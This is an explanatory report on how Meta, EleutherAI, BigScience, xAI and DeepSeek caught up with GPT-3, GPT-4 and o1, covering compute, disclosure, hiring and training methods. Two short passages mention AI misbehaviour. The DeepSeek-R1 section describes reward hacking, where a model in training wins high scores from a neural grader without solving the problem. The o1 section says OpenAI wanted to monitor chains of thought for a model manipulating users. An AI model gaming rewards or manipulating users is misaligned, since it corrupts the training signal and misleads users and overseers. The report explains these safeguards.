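Meta may have caused some of the trouble itself. It planned a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the rate OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Meta also used smaller batches of text and different data, so it's unclear from the records whether OpenAI's rate would have prevented the divergences.

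A normal methods section would leave most of this out. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a team could find out which mid-run changes helped only by repeating the run without each of them, at enormous cost. Developers therefore finish with a working model and a set of habits that they can't fully justify. Small trial runs are only a partial substitute, and one topic of an @Scale conference talk on OPT-175B was the limits of applying small-scale results to larger runs. Meta published its code and the team's logbook, which is 114 pages long according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

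The failures and experiments also cost money. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million and that computing for the whole project cost $6 million. The second figure relies on a rough multiplier for trial and error and may be too high. Zhang and colleagues put the total, including downtime and side experiments, at only about twice the cost of the final run.

### How close OPT-175B came to GPT-3

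Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tests. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three, while some of the others were too small to give a stable result. It was slightly further behind when the prompt included examples. The team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test even when they ran GPT-3 itself through the API, so part of the measured gap may come from differences in how the two companies ran the tests.

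Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average. His limit for a successful replication was also 2%, which he concedes is somewhat arbitrary. With a slightly stricter limit, nobody would have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022.

The models differed more in behaviour that depends on the training text. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech but more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that both differences came from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data. They also found that the model handled direct instructions badly, and they considered the technology premature for commercial use.

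Google had published PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, a month earlier, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it generally did better than the other models they compared. Meta had reached the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, but was still behind the leading developers of 2022.

### Why GPT-NeoX stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI says it began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. Most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning. The group released the Pile, a training dataset, at the end of 2020 and two models in 2021. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February 2022 with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

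CoreWeave, a young cloud company, lent the group GPUs free of charge because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need to train large models. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained on 96 A100s, about a tenth as many as Meta used. At the speed they achieved, GPT-3's training computation would have taken those chips more than ten months without interruption. EleutherAI (2022) blamed a chip shortage for months of delivery delays.

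OpenAI's disclosures helped Black and colleagues, who could not afford to search for good hyperparameters at this size and took them from the GPT-3 paper instead. They chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. A coding error made one component of the network differ from the design, and they noticed it too late to restart training on their small budget. Small experiments later suggested that the error did no harm.

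InfoQ (2022) reported that the finished model was good at science and mathematics but weaker on ordinary language tasks. Black and colleagues call the training data the "biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3.

The group seems to have stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked compute, but it may also have lacked the skills to replicate GPT-3. Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. He later put the chance that the team had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought this estimate was too high because the group had never dealt with the problems of a training run that large.

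The group's statements from early 2022 give little support to the other explanation, that some members had become reluctant to speed up a race towards larger models. Black and colleagues argued that safety researchers needed open access to large models, and that keeping weights private was not enough to prevent misuse. Reluctance could better explain why EleutherAI did not build a larger model afterwards, but a simpler explanation is that OPT-175B and BLOOM had made large models available to researchers. EleutherAI says that its focus broadened as public access improved.

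### BLOOM and public money

BLOOM reached GPT-3's size with public money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the BigScience project with French public research bodies, and researchers from many institutions volunteered. French agencies provided computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. The team trained BLOOM on 384 A100s for three and a half months. The run had loss spikes too, and like Meta, the team kept a public record of it. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists that record among the best sources for learning how to handle unstable training.

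BLOOM's developers wanted a model for many languages, so they did not copy GPT-3. They released BLOOM in July 2022, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, and anyone could download it. It was probably not quite as good as GPT-3. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better.

The French state supplied the machines, but Hugging Face and the volunteers did most of the engineering. Cottier found no GPT-3-like model that a university or government laboratory had built alone. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, trained GLM-130B in 2022 on computing time from Zhipu.AI, now called Z.ai.

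### What slowed followers down

Cottier concludes that the cost of computing was the biggest obstacle and expertise the second biggest. For a typical project he estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the text. He admits that salaries understate how hard it is to find people who have trained models of this size. He thinks a team needed at least two years of such experience between its members.

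This result follows partly from his definition, which counts a model as GPT-3-like only if its developer used at least 10²³ FLOP. A group with less compute could not have made the list, however clever its methods were.

Compute explains EleutherAI's case, but not Meta's. Cottier estimates that Meta needed only 78 days from the start of the project to the finished model, and the paper came out four months later. About 16 of the 23 months had therefore passed before Meta began. During that time, it trained other large models and gained experience from them. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, seven times as much as Meta's, and newer chips account for much of the difference.

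Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced that a much larger model would be worth the money until GPT-3 came out. He guesses that its publication brought their work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models but that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push. Cottier therefore ranks publicity as the factor that most helped followers, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools.

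The most important tool was Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for spreading a model over many GPUs. OpenAI had not released its own software for this, but Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience could all build on Nvidia's instead.

Cottier also estimated what individual disclosures were worth:

| Detail | Did followers have it? | Estimated effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved EleutherAI 1 month (0 to 3) |
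| Training code | No | Cost EleutherAI 2 months (1 to 6) and Meta 2 weeks (1 to 6) |
| Dataset and the code to prepare it | No | Cost EleutherAI 4 weeks (1 to 10) |

If these guesses are right, OpenAI's secrecy about code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three months and Meta by much less. More generally, Cottier estimates that published hyperparameters save a follower 8% of its total computing cost, with an interval of 1 to 20%. IBM's search for hyperparameters took a fifth of the budget for its Granite model, at the top of that range. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, architecture and training compute, so none of this shows what happens when a leader hides those too.

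A leader can also delay its paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. He believes the delays slowed followers significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3, because its publication led other companies to try building similar models. By the time DeepMind could have published Gopher, those companies already had OpenAI's example and most of its method.

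### How Cottier's predictions turned out

Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models, and they did. The developers of all nine models in his study had published the architecture and hyperparameters, but three months after he finished, OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. He was 65% confident that Google would release the weights of fewer of its best models, and he has been mostly right. Google has kept the weights of its leading Gemini models private but released those of its smaller Gemma models.

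Cottier also expected that reaching GPT-3's level would take much less compute. Using DeepMind's newer scaling law, he calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, would be enough. In February 2023 Meta released a 13-billion-parameter model and reported that it beat GPT-3 on most tests. Its training used about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which was too little for it to count as GPT-3-like under his definition, despite those results.

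His broadest prediction was that compute would remain the main bottleneck and that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. Leading models have become far more expensive to build, but other developers have not taken longer to catch up. Most estimates put open-weight models in 2026 between two and ten months behind, compared with 23 months for OPT-175B. One likely reason is that well-funded followers no longer wait more than a year to start.

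## Meta and xAI: catching up with large budgets

Cottier found that the cost of computing was the main obstacle for groups that tried to rebuild GPT-3. But Meta and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, could afford some of the largest chip clusters in the world and pay researchers more than most rivals could. Each has produced a model close to the frontier, and each has also fallen well behind it, so their record gives some idea of how far a large budget helps a developer catch up.

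### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

Meta and xAI were trying to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 without fully disclosing how it was built. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the standard network design for language models, trained to predict the next piece of text in public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever gave competition as the main reason. He said OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly, and that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew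 more capable.

Followers still learned something. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to the small runs, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI kept the constants to itself, but rivals now knew that such forecasts could work for a run of this size. OpenAI's staff gave away a little more in interviews. They told Kahn that they had spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pre-training, that they had used feedback from ChatGPT's users, and that GPT-4 itself had written some of the conversations they trained it on.

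GPT-4's size was hard to estimate. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated it from the published loss curve. If the whole network ran for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), GPT-4 would have about 17 trillion parameters and would have needed 28 trillion tokens of training text. If it was a *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the network runs for each token, the estimate fell to about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The larger estimate implies a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than a hundredth of that, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. A developer who believed the larger estimate might have decided that it couldn't match GPT-4. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, which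 OpenAI has never confirmed.

### Who matched GPT-4, and when

Google claimed in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model to overtake GPT-4 on the ECI, almost a year after GPT-4's release. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, which change slightly between editions of the index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-4 | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
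|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | – | 125.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 11.5 | 126.6 | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 14 | 125.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 14 | 132.3 | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 127.7 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-2 | xAI | December 2024 | 21 | 130.4 | Undisclosed |

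DeepSeek-V2 counts as a match under Epoch's lenient rule, although its score is slightly lower. Google improved Gemini 1.5 Pro later in 2024, so its score may partly reflect the improved version. The date for Grok-2 is when developers could first use it through an API, but xAI had shown a test version in August.

No later model has led for nearly as long as GPT-4 did. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has stayed in the lead for about seven weeks.

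Anthropic had an advantage over the other followers and was the least typical of them, because former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021. Meta had to work out for itself how to reach GPT-4's level, and it published far more than Anthropic about how it did so.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, with downloadable weights, on 23 July 2024. Raschka counts a 71-day lag from GPT-4o, but GPT-4, released 16 months before Llama 3.1, is the better starting point for estimating how long the work took.

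Because Meta disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate the compute. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct its weights. The total is therefore

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which agrees with the figure that Meta published, according to Epoch AI. It is about 1.8 times the estimate for GPT-4, though still within that estimate's interval. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final run would have cost about $62 million.

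Meta increased its training compute quickly. Llama 2 70B, its best model a year before Llama 3.1 405B, took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 113.6 on the ECI. Llama 3.1 405B took 47 times as much compute and scored 14 points higher.

Meta's money also bought a smoother training run. The company trained on up to 16,000 GPUs, 16 times as many as for OPT-175B, and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. Its software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by engineers. Two years earlier, the OPT team had restarted a much smaller run by hand at least 35 times.

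Meta used its compute freely, choosing a dense network because it considered a mixture of experts riskier to train. DeepSeek-V2, a mixture of experts, scored only two points lower than Llama on the ECI with less than a thirtieth of the compute. The gap was clearer on the GPQA science questions, where Llama scored 51%, DeepSeek-V2 42%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 33%. So the extra compute added some real capability, but inefficiently.

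On the day of the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Meta seemed to have shown that a company with enough money could match a secret model and give the result away.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta's next generation of models did badly. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick, the better one, scored 132.7 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's first reasoning models had passed almost seven months earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 144. Among models with open weights, DeepSeek's R1 was also well ahead, at 139.3.

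Meta's plans for Llama 4 were ambitious, although Maverick itself took far less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. By Meta's figures, Maverick used 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta intended it as a cheap model and trained it partly on the outputs of a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta planned to train it on at least 30 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 while it was still in training, postponed it, and never released it.

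In July 2025, SemiAnalysis blamed technical and organisational mistakes. To save computation, Meta had divided long texts into blocks, which made it harder for the model to connect ideas across the boundaries. Partway through training, Meta changed how the network assigned tokens to experts. It also switched from public web data to text from its own crawler, which the team struggled to clean and deduplicate. SemiAnalysis added that rival groups inside Meta pursued different research directions and that nobody with enough experience chose between them. Meta has not confirmed this account, which relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, most of the errors concerned decisions that a leading laboratory tests in small experiments before a large run, and developers rarely publish the know-how behind such decisions.

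Meta also damaged its credibility by entering a specially tuned version of Maverick in a popular ranking based on users' votes. That version came second. The downloadable version later placed 32nd.

### New people and a closed model

Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta disputed. Meta's capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres and servers, was about $72 billion. In October Meta cut around 600 jobs from its older AI teams.

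The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after it was set up. Epoch AI gave the model 155.1 points on the ECI, compared with 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, and 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best available model. Over the previous year, Meta's gap to the leader had shrunk from more than 11 points to less than three.

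Tiny differences in score change how many months that represents. In the edition of the index that gave Muse Spark 155.1 points, the frontier had passed that score 62 days earlier, on 5 February 2026. A later edition lowered Muse Spark to 154.6, just below the 154.7 of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025. The lag in that edition was almost four months.

Meta says it rebuilt its pre-training during those nine months, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that the new recipe could reach Llama 4 Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta made this comparison itself, against a weak predecessor, and outsiders cannot repeat it because Meta did not release the recipe. Still, it suggests that Meta improved its methods as well as buying more chips.

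Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that the first reports of a retreat from openness were about internal talk of abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, although Meta said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models. Meta had meanwhile benefited from other developers' openness. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it was training its next model partly on the outputs of open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI.

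Meta still trailed the leading models after its recovery. In a July 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, level with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 led with 60, and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57.

### xAI and Colossus

xAI started with no model, no data centre and no staff. Musk founded it in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and introduced a team of twelve that July. Most of them came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft, so xAI began with the experience that Cottier thought a new team would need years to acquire.

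xAI then built computing capacity unusually fast. It says it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of its Colossus cluster in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and added another 100,000 in 92 days. It brought in gas turbines so that it didn't have to wait for a full connection to the power grid.

xAI presented Grok 3 in February 2025 and said the model used ten times the compute of Grok-2. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on the ECI, below the 142.3 that OpenAI's o1 had reached two months earlier.

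Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025 and came closer to the frontier. Epoch AI gave it 147.4 points, practically the same as OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which had come out 84 days earlier. But OpenAI had announced o3 and its test results in December 2024, and the lag is more than six months if counted from then. In an older edition of the index, Grok 4 was also about a point behind o3-pro, a stronger version of o3 that OpenAI had released in June.

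xAI may have paid heavily for this result. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Its equally speculative figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 days later, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If both are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI for a model that scored 2.6 points lower. xAI said it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a much larger share than was usual at the time. Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

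These figures cover only the training of the released models. According to Epoch AI's accounts of AI companies' spending, most compute goes to experiments. OpenAI may have spent heavily to find a recipe that made GPT-5 cheap to train, while xAI may have put more of its chips into the final run. If so, their total spending would differ by less than a factor of seven.

### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.8

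xAI did not keep up this pace. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored 148.9 on the ECI, less than two points above Grok 4. The frontier had moved about nine points in the same nine months. GPT-5 had reached Grok 4.3's level in August 2025, so xAI's lag had grown from less than three months to more than eight.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business became known as SpaceXAI. Its next model, Grok 4.5, did better. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company released the model in July and had trained it with Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* adds that the model combined a new base of 1.5 trillion parameters with Cursor's coding data. xAI could not have obtained that data by buying more chips.

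Grok 4.5 scored 54 in the July ranking by Artificial Analysis, six points behind Claude Fable 5 and three behind Kimi K3. It cost less than a third as much to use as GPT-5.5. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)).

In November Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that his engineers had spent considerable time cleaning fine-tuning examples and had rewritten much of the training software. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no test results. Even if he is right, Grok 5 will arrive about four months after Opus 5.5, and Anthropic has already released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.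 In late November thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* described Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 family as competing for the lead.

### What recruits can carry with them

Hiring a rival's researchers is the most direct way to learn what it has not published. An engineer who has worked on a frontier model knows which methods failed, which settings worked and which problems to expect, and can apply much of this without copying any files. California, where most of these companies employ their researchers, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees to take documents or code, or to reveal specific confidential methods. It lets them use their general skill, but the boundary between that and confidential methods is hard to police in practice.

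Meta's new division is the best test so far. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and other recruits had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Llama 4 had no reasoning model that could compete with o1, but nine months after the recruits arrived, Muse Spark was close to the frontier. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they brought the missing methods with them.

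But Meta also gained more chips, new managers and access to Scale AI's data expertise at the same time. DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025, so Meta could learn the basic idea without hiring OpenAI's staff. The claimed tenfold reduction in compute is the best sign that know-how mattered, because a company can't achieve that just by buying more of the same hardware. Some of the reduction may have come from correcting the mistakes in Llama 4, which experienced people could do without a rival's secrets.

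Recruits also need time to turn what they know into a model. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned all of a leader's methods on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. xAI has also lost people. By February 2026, about half of its founding team had left, which may have contributed to Grok 4.3's weak results, though no public evidence connects the two.

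The best-known lawsuits about such moves concern people who left a follower for a leader. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about Grok before he took a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired xAI's staff to obtain source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. The cases show that companies think departing staff can take valuable secrets with them. They provide no evidence that Meta or xAI caught up by getting secrets from new hires, and a lawsuit about copied files would not cover what engineers remember.

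### Near the frontier, but rarely first

These cases may be evidence that chips and hired researchers are enough to close the gap, since xAI went from nothing to the level of o3 in a little over two years and Meta recovered from Llama 4 in one year. Another reading is that large budgets get a developer near the frontier but not into the lead. The table compares each model with the best one available at its release. Both scores in a row come from the same edition of the index, and the last column uses Epoch AI's calculation that the frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since September 2024.

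| Model | Released | ECI | Best available model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0 | 11.3 | 10 |
| Grok 3 (API) | April 2025 | 138.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3-pro, 148.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 | 9.0 | 8 |

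None of the five models was the best available on this measure. Grok 4 has the strongest case for having led, because it topped an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index for about four weeks, until GPT-5 appeared. ECI scores are uncertain enough that it may also have been level with o3-pro. So a large budget can probably put a developer in the lead for a short time, but neither company has stayed there.

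The gaps also vary far more than the budgets did. Meta was among the world's biggest chip buyers when it released both Llama 4 and Muse Spark, yet Llama 4 was 11 points behind and Muse Spark less than three. xAI owned Colossus when it made both Grok 4 and Grok 4.3. Something other than compute must explain much of the difference, and accounts of Llama 4 point to poor decisions about data and design.

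More developers are also now close to the frontier. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, quotes a calculation that the best model's score used to be 26% higher than that of a model at the 90th percentile and is now only 6% higher. These percentages mean little on their own because Epoch AI chose the scale's reference points arbitrarily, but Artificial Analysis found similar crowding in July 2026, when six companies had models within ten points of the top. Two of the six, Moonshot and Z.ai, have far smaller budgets than Meta, so a very large budget may not be necessary for catching up.

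Large budgets gave Meta and xAI the chance to try again after a failure. Meta abandoned a model with nearly two trillion parameters, replaced the people in charge, and was close to the frontier again a year after Llama 4. EleutherAI, by contrast, noticed a coding error in GPT-NeoX-20B but could not afford to restart the run.

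## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: rebuilding a method that was not published

Meta had no competitive reasoning model until after it hired people who had worked on OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, with a far smaller budget, released one 130 days after o1-preview. OpenAI had said publicly what kind of training it used, but not how to do it. DeepSeek then published most of its own method, and researchers who tried to reproduce it recorded where they got stuck. The case therefore shows fairly well which details a developer trying to catch up has to work out for itself.

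### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1 on 12 September, disclosed the main idea, which was to use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write a long chain of thought before answering. During training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. Two charts showed accuracy rising with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning and with the amount used for each answer. Both charts had a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain required several times as much compute as the last.

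OpenAI also published scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Its older model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on average, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which users could not yet try, solved 74%.

The post did not describe the reward, the training questions, the algorithm or the size of the model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* also describes the training only in general terms. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but users saw only a model-written summary.

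OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw chains of thought. It hoped to monitor them in future, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage". Monitoring is a reason to show customers only a summary, but not a reason to withhold the reward or the algorithm, which OpenAI could have described without showing anyone a raw chain of thought.

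### Trees of reasoning

Some outsiders suspected that o1 relied on *tree search*, in which a program generates several possible next steps in a solution, scores them, and continues from the most promising ones. The scores come from a *process reward model*, a second model that judges each step, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. OpenAI's post may have encouraged this suspicion, because o1's best AIME result, 93%, came from generating 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. But o1 also scored 74% with a single answer per problem and no ranking.

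*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to replicate o1 that began when the model came out and reached its first results by 8 October. The team, mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to publish its whole process, including failures, so that other groups would not repeat the same mistakes. It did not expect to match o1, because it considered this extremely difficult with the information and resources available.

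The team built trees of reasoning steps for mathematics problems and used existing models to score the steps. It then turned each tree into one long text that kept the wrong turns and the corrections, and fine-tuned a model on these texts. Qin and colleagues call this "journey learning", as opposed to "shortcut learning", which uses only the direct path to the answer. With 327 training examples, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model each scored about eight percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after journey learning than after shortcut learning.

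The experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the conclusion that a small model learns more from worked solutions that include mistakes and corrections than from solutions without them. They believed they had decoded a crucial component of o1, but the experiment can't show how OpenAI produced such solutions.

The second report, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* (2024), followed in November with a much simpler method. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the researchers asked o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, to expand the summaries of its hidden reasoning into full solutions. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-72B on these solutions, and it beat o1-preview on AIME. However, o1-mini also beats o1-preview on AIME, so the fine-tuned model did not necessarily surpass the model that generated its training data.

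The two reports' headline results don't quite prove that copying o1's outputs works better than reconstructing its method, though people have read them that way. The first result came from a model with 7 billion parameters and the second from one ten times as large, on a different test. DeepSeek later made a fairer comparison with its own model, and copying did clearly better. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after training on R1's outputs and 47% after reinforcement learning alone. When copying works this well, a high score doesn't prove that a team has understood o1, so the second report proposes a 100-point checklist that grades replication attempts on transparency alone.

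### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with two simple rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek reached o1's level without tree search. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token.

They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model. Developers normally fine-tune the model on worked solutions written by people first, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. The only instruction in the prompt was to write the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own pair of markers.

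R1-Zero received two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right, which a program checked by comparing it with the known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers properly. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to grade answers because the model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

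The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had published in early 2024, months before o1-preview. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and that of each wrong answer is −0.58, so a rare success has a bigger effect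 on the model than a common one.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is especially difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written. GRPO doesn't use a second network, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning, which suggests that GRPO's advantage is mainly convenience.

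DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and in each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem many times and DeepSeek scored only the most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

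### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it followed instructions badly and its output was hard to read. It also switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. R1-Zero had written the originals, from which DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
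2. It applied reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, now with general requests as well, and used neural reward models to judge helpfulness and safety.

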